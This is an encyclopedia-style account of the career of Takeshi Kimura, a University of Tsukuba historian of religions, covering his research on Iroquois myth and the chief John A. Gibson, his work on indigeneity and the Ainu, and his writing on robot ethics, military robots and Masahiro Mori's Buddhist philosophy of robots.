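# Takeshi Kimura (木村武史): career of a University of Tsukuba scholar of religion who came to write on robots and AI

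## Education, university posts and research on Indigenous religions

Takeshi Kimura (木村武史) is a scholar of religion and a professor at the University of Tsukuba, a national university north-east of Tokyo. Kimura trained in the history of religions at the University of Chicago and first studied the religions and myths of Indigenous North Americans, especially the Iroquois of Ontario. Kimura began working on robots and their ethics in December 2005, according to the University of Tsukuba faculty profile *KIMURA Takeshi*, and later on artificial intelligence (AI), but continued to study Indigenous religions. At a world congress of historians of religions in August 2025, Kimura gave one paper on an AI agent that teaches comparative religion and another on an attempt by local Ainu, the Indigenous people of northern Japan, to reconstruct their religious identity in public space.

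### The history of religions

The Divinity School at Chicago teaches the history of religions as the comparative study of religions through their myths, rituals and symbols. The approach is non-confessional, meaning that scholars neither defend nor attack a faith, and they treat an Iroquois creation story as evidence in the same way as a Christian gospel.

The history of religions relies mainly on comparison. A scholar sets material from a culture that looks remote beside something readers think they know, and asks what the pairing brings out. Jonathan Z. Smith, a historian of religions who wrote *A Pearl* and its companion essays while dean of the College at Chicago, defended the method on the grounds that remote material makes familiar things look strange too, which helps people see them better. He took the idea from the Russian critic Viktor Shklovsky and used it as a test, holding that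 a historian of religions succeeds only if people come to see the familiar more clearly.

Kimura's own account of the field puts more weight on time. It appears in *歴史と文化交渉から考える北米先住民族の宗教と神話* ("The religions and myths of Indigenous North Americans, considered from history and cultural negotiation"), the introduction to a 2022 book on Indigenous North American religion. Kimura writes that a historian of religions follows a tradition down the generations and asks how later people receive and judge the teachings, stories and customs they inherited. But people also live among their contemporaries, so the historian has to study neighbours, trade and the state as well. For the history of Indigenous peoples since the sixteenth century, this means studying colonial conquest, massacre and rule.

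In the introduction, Kimura draws on Wilfred Cantwell Smith, a scholar of comparative religion who proposed treating a religion as a tradition that accumulates over time, together with people's personal faith. Cantwell Smith worked from scriptures and so left out Indigenous North Americans, although he taught in North America. Kimura includes them and widens the idea of tradition, since in their case experience outside religion, such as absorption into the United States and Canada, also accumulates and takes on meaning as tradition.

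### Training and posts

Kimura majored in religion at International Christian University in Tokyo, finishing in 1985, and then entered graduate school at Tsukuba. Tsukuba's profile of Kimura lists an undated master's degree from the university, most likely earned between 1985 and 1989, when Kimura went to Chicago. In *あとがき* (the afterword to the 2022 book), Kimura thanks the late Michio Araki, who taught the basics of the Chicago approach at Tsukuba. Mircea Eliade, the scholar most closely identified with that approach, died in 1986, before Kimura arrived in Chicago. Kimura recalls that the school's way of working changed greatly during the Chicago years, and thinks the change deeply influenced the book's chapters.

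Kimura studied in Chicago from 1989 to 1998, earning a master's degree and a doctorate. Between 1994 and 1996 he did fieldwork at the Six Nations Reserve in Ontario, home to a large Iroquois community. His university profile lists the doctorate but not the dissertation's title. Much of the dissertation is about John A. Gibson, a chief on that reserve.

In 1997, a year before the Chicago period ended, Kimura became a lecturer at Yamaguchi University in western Japan. Kimura was promoted to associate professor there in 2001 and moved to Tsukuba at the same rank in 2002.

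When Kimura became a full professor is less clear than it should be. The National Institute of Informatics (NII) runs KAKEN, a public database of government research grants that also records each grantee's post by year. In its entry for Kimura, NII's *Kimura Takeshi*, one line for 2008 has the rank of professor. Another line, for 2007–2008, has associate professor, and so do the lines for 2011 and for 2013 to 2017. Only from 2018 does the entry have "professor" every year. The line for 2008 is probably a clerical slip, since otherwise Tsukuba would have had to promote Kimura and then take the promotion back. No other source settles the date. The university's profile lists the Yamaguchi posts under "career history" and stops there, while Kimura (2022), in *北米先住民族の宗教と神話の世界* ("The world of religion and myth of Indigenous North American peoples"), has an author's note with the order of the posts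 but no years. (The Japanese word for "associate professor" also changes in the KAKEN lines, from *jokyōju* to *junkyōju* in 2007. Japan renamed the rank nationally that year, so this was no promotion.)

Twelve of the 84 publications that the same NII database lists under Kimura's name belong to Katsuhiko Kimura (木村勝彦), a colleague on two grants who wrote about the Catholic churches of Nagasaki, pilgrimage and tourism. Other people share the name Takeshi Kimura, so the characters 武史 or the KAKEN researcher number, 00294611, identify him more reliably than the romanised name.

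Kimura chaired the international committee of the Japanese Association for Religious Studies from 2014 to 2020, served as a director of the association from October 2016 and became a standing director in October 2025. Kimura has also headed the philosophy programme at the University of Tsukuba since April 2023. Kimura's listed courses there for 2026 include an introduction to comparative religion and a seminar for doctoral students in philosophy.

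### A chief who told myths

Kimura's first book is a Japanese-language study of the myths of the Iroquois, or Hotinonshonni, a spelling of their name for themselves. The university's profile dates it to March 2000, but Kimura's afterword gives 2003, perhaps because of a slip or a later printing. *The Biographical Essay of John A. Gibson (1850-1912), the Seneca Chief*, an English essay that partly overlaps with the book, sets out the argument in detail. Kimura wrote it at Yamaguchi in about 1998 and 1999 but did not publish it until 2012.

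Gibson was a hereditary chief of the Seneca, one of the six Iroquois nations, and lost his sight at thirty-one in a lacrosse game. Ethnologists from Canada and the United States came to him for decades, and what he told them became a main source for later scholars. William Fenton, a leading historian of the Iroquois, saw Gibson's long, orderly versions of the old stories as an effort to save as much as possible of a culture under threat. Kimura accepts this view but argues that Gibson also had a political purpose. A reform party on the reserve wanted an elected council to replace the hereditary chiefs, and officials at the Canadian Department of Indian Affairs were considering the change. In Kimura's reading, Gibson told the creation story partly to claim authority for the council on which he sat.

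The evidence comes from archives that earlier scholars had not used for Gibson's life. Kimura read the council's minutes on microfilm and the letter book of E. D. Cameron, the government's superintendent on the reserve. In April 1899 Cameron reported to his department that no more than a third of the people favoured the change, and warned of trouble if the government abolished the hereditary system. Kimura also worked through an account of Gibson's early life that Gibson's widow had dictated, which survives in Cayuga and is almost entirely about lacrosse. Kimura attributes this focus to young men winning standing on the playing field when they could no longer win it in war.

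Gibson appears in these papers as a less consistent traditionalist than in the older literature. Iroquois custom passed property through the mother's line, but Gibson and his brother George did not appeal to it when the council proposed dividing their late father's land among his widow and children. They objected because the plan would have had their youngest brother buy them out. Gibson also took loans from the council. When it stopped paying pensions for blindness in 1908, it made an exception only for him, which Kimura attributes to his rank.

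The minutes are good evidence about land, loans and pensions, but Gibson's reasons for telling a myth are harder to establish. Kimura describes the task as "imagining history" on the basis of archival research. The political motive is a plausible inference from Gibson's work on the council and the dispute around it. On this reading, a story about the beginning of the world is also evidence of reserve politics around 1900.

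Jacob E. Thomas, a hereditary chief of the Cayuga, helped Kimura by translating the widow's account aloud into English during a week in the summer of 1995 and another in the spring of 1996. The article *The Cayuga Chief Jacob E. Thomas* (Kimura, 1998) examines how Thomas taught language on the reserve, the teaching materials he made and how people there reacted to them.

### Written myths as products of contact

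In the 2022 book, Kimura makes this a general method. He treats a written myth as a product of "cultural negotiation", the exchange that takes place when peoples meet, usually on unequal terms. The Indigenous societies in the book passed their stories on by word of mouth. When an ethnographer of the late nineteenth century wrote a story down, the text came out of a meeting between an oral culture and a literate one, and Kimura wants to know who told it, to whom and in what circumstances. He interprets the texts in their historical setting and does not ask whether myths preserve memories of real events. One limitation of the method is that a text that came out of contact is weak evidence for what people believed before contact.

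Its ten chapters are divided into three parts. One chapter is about how eighteenth-century Jesuit missionaries and Algonquian peoples misunderstood each other over beaver bones, laughter and dreams. Others cover Haida stories from the Pacific coast, as told by the blind narrator Ghandl, and the windigo, a cannibal monster that a human can turn into. The last part covers the lives of Gibson, Thomas and the Haida artist Bill Reid.

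The chapter on Maasaw, a Hopi deity of the earth and of death, applies the method to a single figure. Kimura first published it in 2004, in a volume Araki edited. It covers the study of Indigenous religions in a global age, then ethnographers' accounts of Maasaw, and then Maasaw and the Hopi in history. The chapter on "mother earth" among the Iroquois dates from 1996. In it, Kimura traces how the myth became a text before discussing the phrase "our mother, the earth" and the family tree of the mythical beings. In the afterword, Kimura admits to not noticing at the time that this article already contained the theme of the later book. The chapters span more than twenty years and their questions change, but while revising them Kimura found a consistent interest in contact and negotiation between cultures.

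Kimura acknowledges in the introduction being a scholar of non-Indigenous origin who interprets material that other outsiders wrote down. According to the afterword, the Council of the Haida Nation holds the copyright in Ghandl's stories. Kimura also criticizes historians in the introduction for noticing Indigenous peoples chiefly as the losers of wars and the victims of massacres, and paying less attention to their religious responses. Kimura finds creativity in those responses, as in the prophet movements and the Ghost Dance, a late nineteenth-century religious movement.

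### Mount Tai, the Ainu and the idea of indigeneity

At Yamaguchi, Kimura had also begun to write on East Asia. From 1998 Kimura belonged to a team there that studied ideas of the sacred in medieval Japanese thought, and in 2000–2001 led a project on the sacred mountains of East Asia and their relation to cities. The main case was Mount Tai in eastern China, the subject of a 21-page article in 2002. NII lists the project's keywords as kingship, the land of the dead, Taoism, sun worship, water, and the *feng* and *shan* rites, in which emperors sacrificed to heaven and earth at the mountain. At Mount Tai, a sacred story is tied to an emperor's claim to power, much as Gibson's creation myth is tied to a reserve council's. A study of water and sacred stories at Izumo, a region of old shrines in western Japan, followed in 2005.

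Most of Kimura's work on the Ainu dates from after the turn to robots. Kimura published a chapter in 2017 on how Ainu people maintain and revive their ancestral religion, another in 2023 on their struggle for sovereignty and religious freedom, and the article "Ainu Religion" in the *Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Religion* in 2024. Over the same years, Kimura began to question the concept of indigeneity, the quality of belonging to a place as its first people. Kimura called it "hybrid and liquid" in a 2017 article and criticised the concept in a 2025 article, using the religion of the Diné (Navajo) as the example. A government grant of 2.99 million yen for 2023–2025 funded research on how Indigenous North Americans construct their indigeneity by their own methods, and on what counts as authentic or mixed in the result.

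KAKEN lists seventeen grants for Kimura, who led only three of them: the project on sacred mountains, the recent one on indigeneity, and a 2013–2016 project on religious teaching, business and the environment in Indonesia. None of the three is about robots or AI. Kimura was a team member on a project about robots that help older people and children communicate (2015–2019) and on another about public acceptance of self-driving cars (2020–2024), both led by other Tsukuba researchers.

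## The turn to robot ethics, 2005–2014

Kimura, a scholar of Iroquois myth, began working on robots before receiving either of two robot-related grants, so the grants don't explain the change of subject. In *The Military Usages of the Robot Technology and Their Roboethical Issues* (2011), Kimura recalls starting about five years earlier, which fits the date of December 2005 on the university profile. Kimura traces the idea to an experimental project on how people think about life in a society where living things and machines are fusing, which prompted Kimura's first chapter on robots, published in 2007. The project was part of a humanities and social sciences programme run by the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science (JSPS), a government research funder.

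Kimura's interest in robots arose about halfway through a sustainability project, "Millennial Sustainable Studies", which the University of Tsukuba lists as running from December 2003 to March 2008. The sustainability project and the experimental project probably had the same sponsor. JSPS began running interdisciplinary projects of this kind in fiscal 2003, according to a briefing paper on joint research from Japan's education ministry (2023). Yuzo Kato (2005), in *社会制度の持続性とは？* ("What is the sustainability of social institutions?"), places "millennium sustainability studies" in a research area of what looks like the same programme. Kimura may well have met the question of life and machines through colleagues there. But there is no direct evidence that the experimental project grew out of the sustainability one, and Kato's group was working on a subject far removed from robots, a comparison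 of the Ainu and the Ryukyu Islands as trading societies.

Kimura's 2007 chapter, "The myth of robotics and the beginnings of roboethics", appeared in a book on myth and the present day, so he approached robots through a subject he already knew. Shinpei Okamoto (2013), in *日本におけるロボット倫理学* ("Robot ethics in Japan"), counts it among the early works that introduced foreign debates on robot ethics to Japanese readers. Okamoto also credits Kimura with noticing that Japanese research on humanoid robots had an unspoken aim of putting a soul into the robot. Other Japanese writers of the period made related points. Naho Kitano, for example, explained Japanese ease with robots by animism, the belief that even manufactured things can have souls.

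### Roboethics and the Cybernics programme

Roboethics is the study of the ethical questions that arise when people bring robots into society. The Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio coined the word in 2002 and proposed it publicly at a symposium in Sanremo in early 2004. Nuclear physicists, bioengineers and computer scientists had faced the ethics of their work only under pressure from alarming events or public concern, and Veruggio wanted roboticists to start sooner. More than 50 scientists and technologists contributed to the plan he presents in *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*. They looked about ten years ahead and focused on the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots, leaving aside whether robots might one day be conscious or deserve rights.

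In *What does Fusion of Robot Technology and Human mean*, an article from about 2013, Kimura uses "roboethics" broadly enough to include the question of whether a machine with AI can bear responsibility, which other writers were calling "machine ethics". Kimura declines to start from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics or from the charter that Chiba University published for its roboticists in 2007. Kimura supports a wide sense of "ethics" by citing Veruggio's group, which had brought Catholic ethicists into its discussions.

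Kimura pursued these questions within Cybernics, a Tsukuba research programme on the fusion of humans, machines and information systems. Its leader was Yoshiyuki Sankai, the engineer who developed HAL, a robot suit that moves in time with the wearer's body and helps with walking. Kimura dates the programme to 2008–2012, but according to the University of Tsukuba's *SANKAI Yoshiyuki* profile, Sankai led it as a government-backed "Global Centre of Excellence" from June 2007 to March 2011. Sankai also oversaw research support for Cybernics under a Cabinet Office scheme from 2010 to 2014, so Kimura may have combined the two, or may have meant the years he took part.

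Kimura's task was to study the ethical problems of next-generation robots, which work among people, unlike industrial robots kept apart in factories. Kimura approached the work from the humanities, and calls the chance to work with a group of roboticists very valuable.

The programme also brought in outsiders, including the philosopher Rafael Capurro, who surveyed the field at a Cybernics workshop in September 2009. The programme printed an updated version of the survey in a special issue on roboethics. In *THE QUEST FOR ROBOETHICS*, Capurro (2011) wanted an "intercultural roboethics" that would compare how societies with different values see robots. Kimura's work rests on the similar premise that roboticists build to the norms and expectations of their own culture, so Europeans, Americans and Japanese naturally argue about different things.

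"Robethical Arguments and Applied Ethics: Being a Good Citizen", Kimura's chapter for the programme's English-language book, is dated 2012 in Kimura's own citation, with pages 249–257, but February 2014 in the university profile, with pages 289–298. The different page numbers suggest that Kimura cited the book while it was still in production and that it came out in 2014.

### A robot for children to look after

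Kimura's closest collaborator among the engineers was Fumihide Tanaka, who had developed entertainment and educational robots at Sony, according to CNN (2018). Designers had usually made educational robots act as teachers or carers, but in 2009 Tanaka proposed a "care-receiving robot", which children teach and look after. The University of Tsukuba's *care receiving robot* page gives the hypothesis that children will learn of their own accord by teaching. For instance, a child who shows a robot how to write a letter also practises that letter.

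Tanaka and Kimura wrote two short papers on the idea. The first, a three-page conference paper from 2009, offers "a scenario based on ethical consideration" for using robots in early education. The second, published in *Interaction Studies* in June 2010, presents the robot as a tool for teachers. Kimura, who worked mainly on the intellectual and cultural side, describes the robot as a supplementary teaching aid.

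Most of the evidence that the robot works comes from Tanaka's later research. Tanaka's team tried the idea in vocabulary and handwriting lessons and reported that it helped children learn "very effectively", though this is the inventor's own assessment. Some of the early experiments used Nao, a humanoid robot 25 inches (64 cm) high. Tanaka and Shizuko Matsuzoe published classroom experiments on vocabulary in 2012. A government grant supported the research from 2011 to 2015, according to KAKEN's *Education Support Using a Care-Receiving Robot for Children*. By 2019 the laboratory was turning the robot into a product. The two papers with Kimura came before most of the tests.

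Some critics objected that Tanaka had put robots in charge of small children. Kimura replies that Tanaka had brought a robot into a nursery school to find out how children develop by caring for it, not to have it care for them. In Kimura's view, the critics seemed to have relied on scraps of television coverage instead of reading the papers. Kimura does not blame only them, since people outside robotics rarely see the latest results directly and engineers have to explain their work better. Kimura co-wrote the two papers and so had a stake in the dispute. The reply answers the charge that robots were minding children, but it leaves open whether small children should form a bond with a machine that cannot return it.

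### American military robots

In July 2011 Kimura published an article on "twin" robot technologies, HAL for welfare and the exoskeleton for soldiers. Kimura notes elsewhere that the idea of an exoskeleton came out of Cold War military work. Kimura's article on American military robots had appeared that March. It begins by contrasting Japanese roboticists, who strongly disliked military uses of their technology, with the US Department of Defense, which planned to equip its army, navy and air force with robotic weapons by 2032.

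Kimura doubts that mature technology alone explains the American plans and looks for a cultural reason. In his account, Americans made their country through violence, by taking land from Indigenous peoples, running an economy on slavery and winning independence in a war. The Second Amendment protects the right to bear arms, and the gun became a symbol of freedom. Kimura writes that samurai in Japan's age of civil wars thought it cowardly to shoot an enemy from a distance, but Americans accepted guns as proper weapons from the beginning. He sees robot weapons as a continuation of the same habit.

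Okamoto singles out this attention to the value of weapons as original and absent from the foreign literature on robot ethics. American gun culture might help explain the scale of the Pentagon's plans, but it does not explain why countries with other histories wanted the same machines. Kimura mentions that Israel was also developing such weapons, that South Korea had talked of a robot force, and that even Japan's Self-Defence Forces were reportedly considering them.

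In the article, Kimura also uses the history of religions to discuss heroes. He argues that religious meanings survive in hidden form in secular societies. War is a common theme of myth, heroes emerge from it, and their weapons take on symbolic meaning. The American soldier in twentieth-century films such as *Rambo* had a hard, trained body. A soldier with a remote control fights mainly with the brain, and a machine takes the place of the body.

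Kimura calls some of these machines highly ethical, at least for the present, because they keep soldiers out of danger. They include a ground robot of about 15 kilograms that a soldier can carry and send to check a building, and other models that go into sewers and tunnels. The Predator drone is a harder case because its pilot sits in Nevada and kills people in Iraq or Afghanistan without personal risk. One operator, whom Kimura quotes from P. W. Singer's book *Wired for War*, compared the experience to a video game.

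Kimura also cites, from the same book, a scholar in Beirut who said that ordinary Lebanese saw Israel's drones as a sign of coldness and cowardice. Kimura concludes that people who call an enemy a coward still see a human being, so those under attack had kept more of their humanity than the pilots, who saw only figures on a screen. He doubts that such a pilot can become a hero, and fears that drones will produce people who feel nothing when they kill. The evidence for that fear is thin, consisting mostly of a few remarks from Singer's book, and Kimura concedes in a footnote that Singer also found psychological strain among drone pilots.

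Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, had made the opposite case. He argued that human soldiers break under the stress of battle and sometimes murder civilians, and that robots would commit fewer crimes because they lack this weakness. Kimura takes this argument seriously. While he was preparing the article, the case of five American soldiers accused of killing Afghan civilians for sport was widely reported.

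Kimura's main answer is that robots cannot take over every patrol and ground operation, so human soldiers will still be needed and will still face stress. If robots make it easier to start wars, as many experts feared, governments may send more people into combat. To show the existing strain, Kimura writes that one soldier in five attempted suicide in 2007. That figure is far too high to be credible and is probably a misreading of the news report Kimura cites.

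Kimura also weighs the crimes that robots might prevent against the civilians whom drones kill by mistake. The researcher Jutta Weber had reported a sharp rise in such deaths, and a missile can kill many more people than a soldier with a grenade. Kimura adds that soldiers accept danger as part of their work, but civilians have not accepted it. This is a good objection to using drones merely because they keep one's own soldiers safe. It is weaker against Arkin, who was writing about autonomous machines that would follow programmed rules, whereas a human pilot flies the Predator. Kimura recognises this difference.

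Kimura goes much further in the article's English summary, writing that because violence is an everyday fact for most Americans, "probably there is no roboethical concerns" among them about military robots. Kimura cites no opinion survey, and the same summary mentions a "heated" debate over the Predator. In the Japanese text, Kimura says that America has both promoters of military robots and people who urge caution. Kimura offers no evidence that specialists argued while the wider public did not care, though this is possible. The safer reading is that many Americans found robot weapons easy to accept and others objected.

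### What robots reveal about people

Kimura explains most fully in the article of about 2013 why a scholar of religion should care about robots. Kimura, who cannot build a robot and does not own even a robot vacuum cleaner, was drawn to how roboticists work and claims no interest in the technology for its own sake. Roboticists ask what the mind is, or how it relates to the body, then form a hypothesis and build a robot to test it. Kimura thinks this work produces a picture of the human being that differs from both the ancient religious picture and that of modern rationalism.

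To Kimura, machines that move and decide by themselves, recognise themselves or join with a human body seem to extend the human sphere in a new direction. Kimura presents this as an impression and does not try to prove it. It answers an objection Kimura raises, that new technologies have always changed how people see the world and themselves, so robots may be nothing special. Okamoto reports a similar idea from Kohji Ishihara and Tamami Fukushi, who had argued in 2010 that research on social robots could change how people understand themselves, and that older ethics of technology did not cover this.

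Kimura wants the discussion to stay close to real machines, and complains that ethicists often argue from imaginary ones. His main example is a chapter by Jason Borenstein and Yvette Pearson in *Robot Ethics*, a 2012 American collection. They distinguish deep care, in which carer and patient form an emotional bond, from good care, which respects the patient's dignity, and suggest that robots might be able to provide good care. They also warn against handing too much care to robots, as some parents leave children in front of a television. Kimura objects that no robot of the time could take over care. Japanese engineers were making feeding aids and robotic beds, which help carers or let patients do more for themselves.

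The feeding aid is Kimura's best example in favour of robots in care. People who needed someone to feed them can eat without a carer's help, and may feel "I can eat by myself" instead of feeling looked after. The carer also has less to do. Kimura cites no study of how users felt, but the example shows that a machine that helps someone eat raises different questions from one that replaces a nurse.

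Kimura's second complaint about the collection is that its editors could not read work in other languages and so overlooked Japanese debates that were ahead of theirs. Okamoto recounts that one of the editors, Patrick Lin, had told the *Wall Street Journal* that he wanted Japanese contributors but could not find suitable ones. Kimura also admits to perhaps sharing the habit of arguing from imagination, and sees a limit to the demand for realism, since engineers develop robots in order to promote them and somebody therefore has to think about machines that do not exist yet.

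The other examples are brain-machine interfaces, which link brain activity to a machine. Unlike HAL, which works with the wearer's body, they bypass the body altogether. In research at Brown University, a paralysed patient used a brain implant to move a robot arm by thought and drink coffee without help. In Japan, the research institute RIKEN and Toyota had built a wheelchair that users steered through a cap of sensors, without surgery. It analysed their brain waves in 125 milliseconds and could go forward, left or right after about a week of training.

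Kimura takes the coffee experiment to show that an intention is an electrical signal as well as an inner image, and that a brain can use its memory of moving an arm to move something other than its own arm. Scientists had long known about the electrical signals. The second point is the striking one because it separates a person's ability to act from the body that normally carries out the action.

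Kimura then discusses a patient who showed no outward sign of a mind. The neuroscientist Adrian Owen used brain scans to get yes-or-no answers from the patient, whom doctors had considered vegetative. Kimura writes that his feeling on learning of this was hard to put into words. The case raised practical questions for doctors, such as whether to tell the family what a scan reveals and whether such a patient can make decisions about treatment.

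Kimura discusses ethical rules proposed by Mitsuo Kawato, a Japanese researcher on brain-machine interfaces. Under these rules, nobody should use the technology for war or crime, or to read or control a person's mind against their will. People should use it only when the benefits outweigh the risks and costs, and the user has confirmed this. Kimura reads the rules as a list of what the technology might make possible. That goes too far for the devices in the article, because steering a wheelchair in three directions is much simpler than reading a mind.

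Kimura warns against reducing all this to the mechanisation of human beings, because it was becoming hard to tell whether people were growing more like machines or machines more like people. Past inventions produced views of humanity that have since become part of tradition, and Kimura expects robots to do the same, even if the resulting view differs from what religions have taught. Kimura later called this understanding of human beings *imago roboticae*, "in the image of the robot".

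## Masahiro Mori and the human "in imago roboticae", 2015–2019

From 2015 Kimura presented robots to scholars of religion as a subject for their own discipline. An engineering grant supported much of this work. Fumihide Tanaka, with whom Kimura had written the two papers on the care-receiving robot, obtained about 32 million yen of government money for the project *Robot Interfaces that Support Educational Communication between Older People and Children*. Kimura joined as co-investigator in April 2015. The grants database KAKEN credits him with two of the project's six journal articles and seven of its 39 talks. Most of the seven were for scholars of religion, and one from 2017 was titled "The Challenge of Robots/AI to the Study of Religion".

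### School lessons by robot

Japan has many older people and few children. Tanaka (2015) proposed in *Intelligent Interface that Bridges a Gap between Generations* that older people teach school classes from home through robots. In the first year, the team adapted SoftBank's humanoid robot Pepper to link a primary school in Tsukuba with an older person's home in Kawasaki for an origami lesson. According to KAKEN's *2015 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report*, the trial convinced the researchers that the two sides needed some form of physical contact, so they then built a robot that could give a high five.

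The main experiment took place in the school's science club and lasted half a year, including preparation and follow-up. Pupils, teachers and older volunteers tried the system, gave their opinions and tried it again after changes. In the final report *Robot Interfaces that Support Educational Communication between Older People and Children*, Tanaka (2020) writes that the team finished all its planned work a year early. The report covers the system's development at length but includes no results on what the children learned.

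Kimura led the work on ethics and the humanities. In May 2015 he gave a paper on the ethics of robots as a link between generations at the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. Tanaka's team ran a session on the project at the conference three years in a row. In the second year the researchers invited older citizens to try two kinds of robot and discuss them at a workshop. They concluded that they needed to study how people gradually get used to a technology, according to KAKEN's *2016 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report*.

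Kimura's interest in Masahiro Mori predates this grant. His first article on Mori, *Hybridity of robotics and Buddhism*, came out on 23 March 2015, nine days before the project began.

### Mori and the uncanny valley

Mori, born in 1927, is a pioneer of Japanese robotics who founded a robot-building contest for students. He is also a lay Buddhist who practises Zen. He turned to Buddhism because, as an engineering student, he had taken seriously the criticism that engineers have no philosophy. In *The Metaphysical Can Opener*, a portrait of Mori, he tells a visitor that "to learn the robot is to learn Buddhism".

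Outside Japan, Mori is best known for the "uncanny valley", an idea from a two-page essay he wrote in 1970 for the journal *Energy* (W. A. Borody, 2013). In Kimura's summary, people feel nothing in particular towards a robot that does not look human. As it comes to resemble a person, they find it eerie and reject it, but if the likeness improves further, they cross the "valley" and feel close to it.

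Kimura (2015), in *Hybridity of Robotics and Buddhism*, connects this with Rudolf Otto, the German scholar who described the holy as something wholly other that terrifies and attracts people at the same time. Otto had in mind ghosts and monsters as well as God. Kimura thinks Mori probably did not know Otto's work, but he takes the uncanny valley as a sign that a robot can confront people as an "other", which brings it close to religion. The comparison is suggestive but loose, because Otto's worshipper feels dread and fascination at once toward the same thing, while Mori's observer feels them at different degrees of human likeness.

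As in the article on military robots, Kimura follows Mircea Eliade in looking for hidden religious meaning in secular life. Scholars find religious meaning in old stories because the tellers put their understanding of the world into words. Kimura argues that roboticists put their understanding of people and animals into machines, so scholars may look for religious meaning there too. This is the main reason he gives for treating robots within the study of religion. The same reasoning would apply to many other objects, such as maps and anatomical models, since they also express an understanding of the world.

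Kimura got the idea that robotics has a religious side from outside his own discipline. While reading about roboethics, he found a European researcher who traced the Japanese fondness for humanoid robots to Shinto. Mori was a better subject than most roboticists for pursuing this idea. Few of the roboticists Kimura had met connected robot design with the question of how to live, and those who read philosophy usually wanted help with a technical problem, such as what it means for a machine to recognise something.

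### "A robot is already enlightened"

In a 2014 book Mori wrote that giving robots self-awareness would be needless meddling, because a robot is already enlightened and has no human delusions. This puzzled Kimura, because Mori knew that AI researchers were trying to produce something like self-awareness, and because Buddhists normally reach awakening through practice, which a machine does not do. Mori had also called an animal "a machine without any space in it", which made him look like a mechanist, and Kimura could not see how a mechanist could also be a Buddhist.

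The Buddhist teaching that there is no fixed self removes part of the difficulty. Mori adds that even in everyday life the border between oneself and others is vague. A robot without self-awareness does not suffer from the illusion of being a separate self, and an engineer who gave it that illusion would be adding a fault.

This accounts for the missing delusions but not for Mori's habit of treating robots and living things alike. Kimura explains that habit through emptiness (*śūnyatā* in Sanskrit), the teaching that nothing exists independently and that everything arises from changing conditions. Mori calls the power that forms things *saṃskāra* and explains it with electrical appliances. They look very different, but they all work through a few basic effects of electricity, such as heat and magnetism. In Mori's view, a single formative power likewise produced the earth, animals and robots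 out of the same elements. He regards natural and artificial things as belonging to different levels of complexity, and the opposition between living and lifeless as a mistake. Kimura concedes that his unease at the remark about animals may have come from not understanding emptiness well enough.

Mori goes further and finds Buddha-nature, the potential for awakening, in robots. In 1974 he wrote that he had wondered since childhood why dogs are shaped as they are, and that the answer came to him suddenly when he began to design robots. After that, he could say with certainty that a dog has Buddha-nature. Some thirty years later, he thought it obvious that a robot has it too.

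Part of Mori's evidence is the robot contest. Teenagers absorbed in building a robot forget themselves until only the object is left, a state he compares to deep meditation. He thinks they unknowingly experience the world of the *Diamond Sutra*, a Buddhist scripture on emptiness. He calls the robot that leads them there a bodhisattva, a being who helps others towards awakening.

On Kimura's reading, Mori speaks from a standpoint beyond the opposition between "I" and "thing". The statement about enlightenment is then mainly a description of how a robot looks to a person who has stopped dividing the world in this way, and doesn't imply that the robot has experienced or achieved anything. This reading fits a story Mori published in 2018, in which he mentioned that robots have no delusions and his Zen teacher replied that of course they are awakened from the start, since only humans are lost.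 But a stone is awakened in the same sense, so this kind of awakening is not special to robots.

### Kimura's use of Mori

Kimura admires Mori as a rare thinker who explains Buddhism from inside a technological society, and suspects that scientists and engineers may find his explanations easier than the usual ones. He also thinks Mori's call for a "step back" deserves attention. Mori believes technology has become too closely tied to greed and that engineers should turn inward before inventing anything more. The result should be a different kind of technology, such as a boat that uses the river's current to move forward without an engine.

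Kimura has reservations about how far Mori's philosophy extends. Mori hardly mentions robots when he explains Buddhist scriptures, perhaps because the connection is hard to make. Mori also expects religion, by which he means Buddhism, to give people the maturity to control the power of machines. Kimura doubts that it can, since most Japanese now encounter Buddhism only at funerals. Kimura has also never built an electrical appliance, so he understands the argument about electricity intellectually but, unlike Mori, not from experience. Kimura never says whether he believes that a robot has Buddha-nature.

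A year later, Kimura (2016) applied Mori's ideas in *Machine Connecting a Human to a Human*, a two-page paper for the AI society's conference. He objects to justifying robots by productivity and labour shortages. People who argue this way measure human abilities against a robot's functions and then put an economic value on the result. They treat workers as replaceable, and those who can use the technology may push aside those who cannot. Kimura proposes instead to value robots for the ties (*en* in Japanese) they create between people. In Buddhism, *en* also means the conditions through which things arise.

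Tanaka's robots for older people and children are an obvious example of such ties. Kimura also mentions educational robots that strengthen human abilities and conversation robots that might help prevent dementia, though he regards their long-term effects as uncertain. Mori had written little about social robots, which were not well developed in his time. Kimura supposes that he would have approved of them, but this may be wrong, because Mori thought that pet robots nourish only a low level of a person's inner life, a view Kimura had called uncharacteristic of a roboticist.

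Kimura presented on the subject at the American Academy of Religion meeting in Atlanta in November 2015, and in 2018 he published "Masahiro Mori's Buddhist Philosophy of Robot" in *Paladyn*, a robotics journal. The article covers the place of seated meditation in research and development, the *Diamond Sutra* as the background to the robot contest, and Mori's views of Buddhism and robots.

### Two objections

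Shigeki Moro, a scholar of Buddhism at Hanazono University in Kyoto, used both of Kimura's articles on Mori as earlier research. In *AI·佛性·倫理* ("AI, Buddha-nature, ethics", 2020), Moro asks whether an AI or a robot can be a "moral patient", a being that people can wrong. Mori's view of Buddha-nature is little help with this question. If only humans have delusions, then people respect robots for the sake of their own spiritual training. The moral concern is still for the human, and Mori has no reason to treat a robot differently from a stone.

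Moro also questions how traditional Mori's Buddhism is. Buddhists have generally counted animals as sentient beings, but not plants or machines. Mori's wider definition resembles that of Nikkyō Niwano, the founder of the modern lay movement Risshō Kōseikai. Some medieval Japanese Buddhists held that plants can attain Buddhahood. But they thought that plants themselves could resolve to seek awakening and practise for it, whereas Mori reserves practice for humans.

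Moro is criticising Mori, and most of the criticism does not affect Kimura's interpretation. Kimura set out to explain what Mori meant, and his explanation can be accurate even if Mori was unorthodox and robots have no moral standing. Moro's main complaint even supports the 2016 paper, in which Kimura recommends Mori's philosophy because it is centred on human beings. The point about Niwano is a more serious problem for Kimura, who writes in 2015 of "the Buddhist teaching" without mentioning Niwano. A historian of religions might be expected to ask whose Buddhism Mori had learned.

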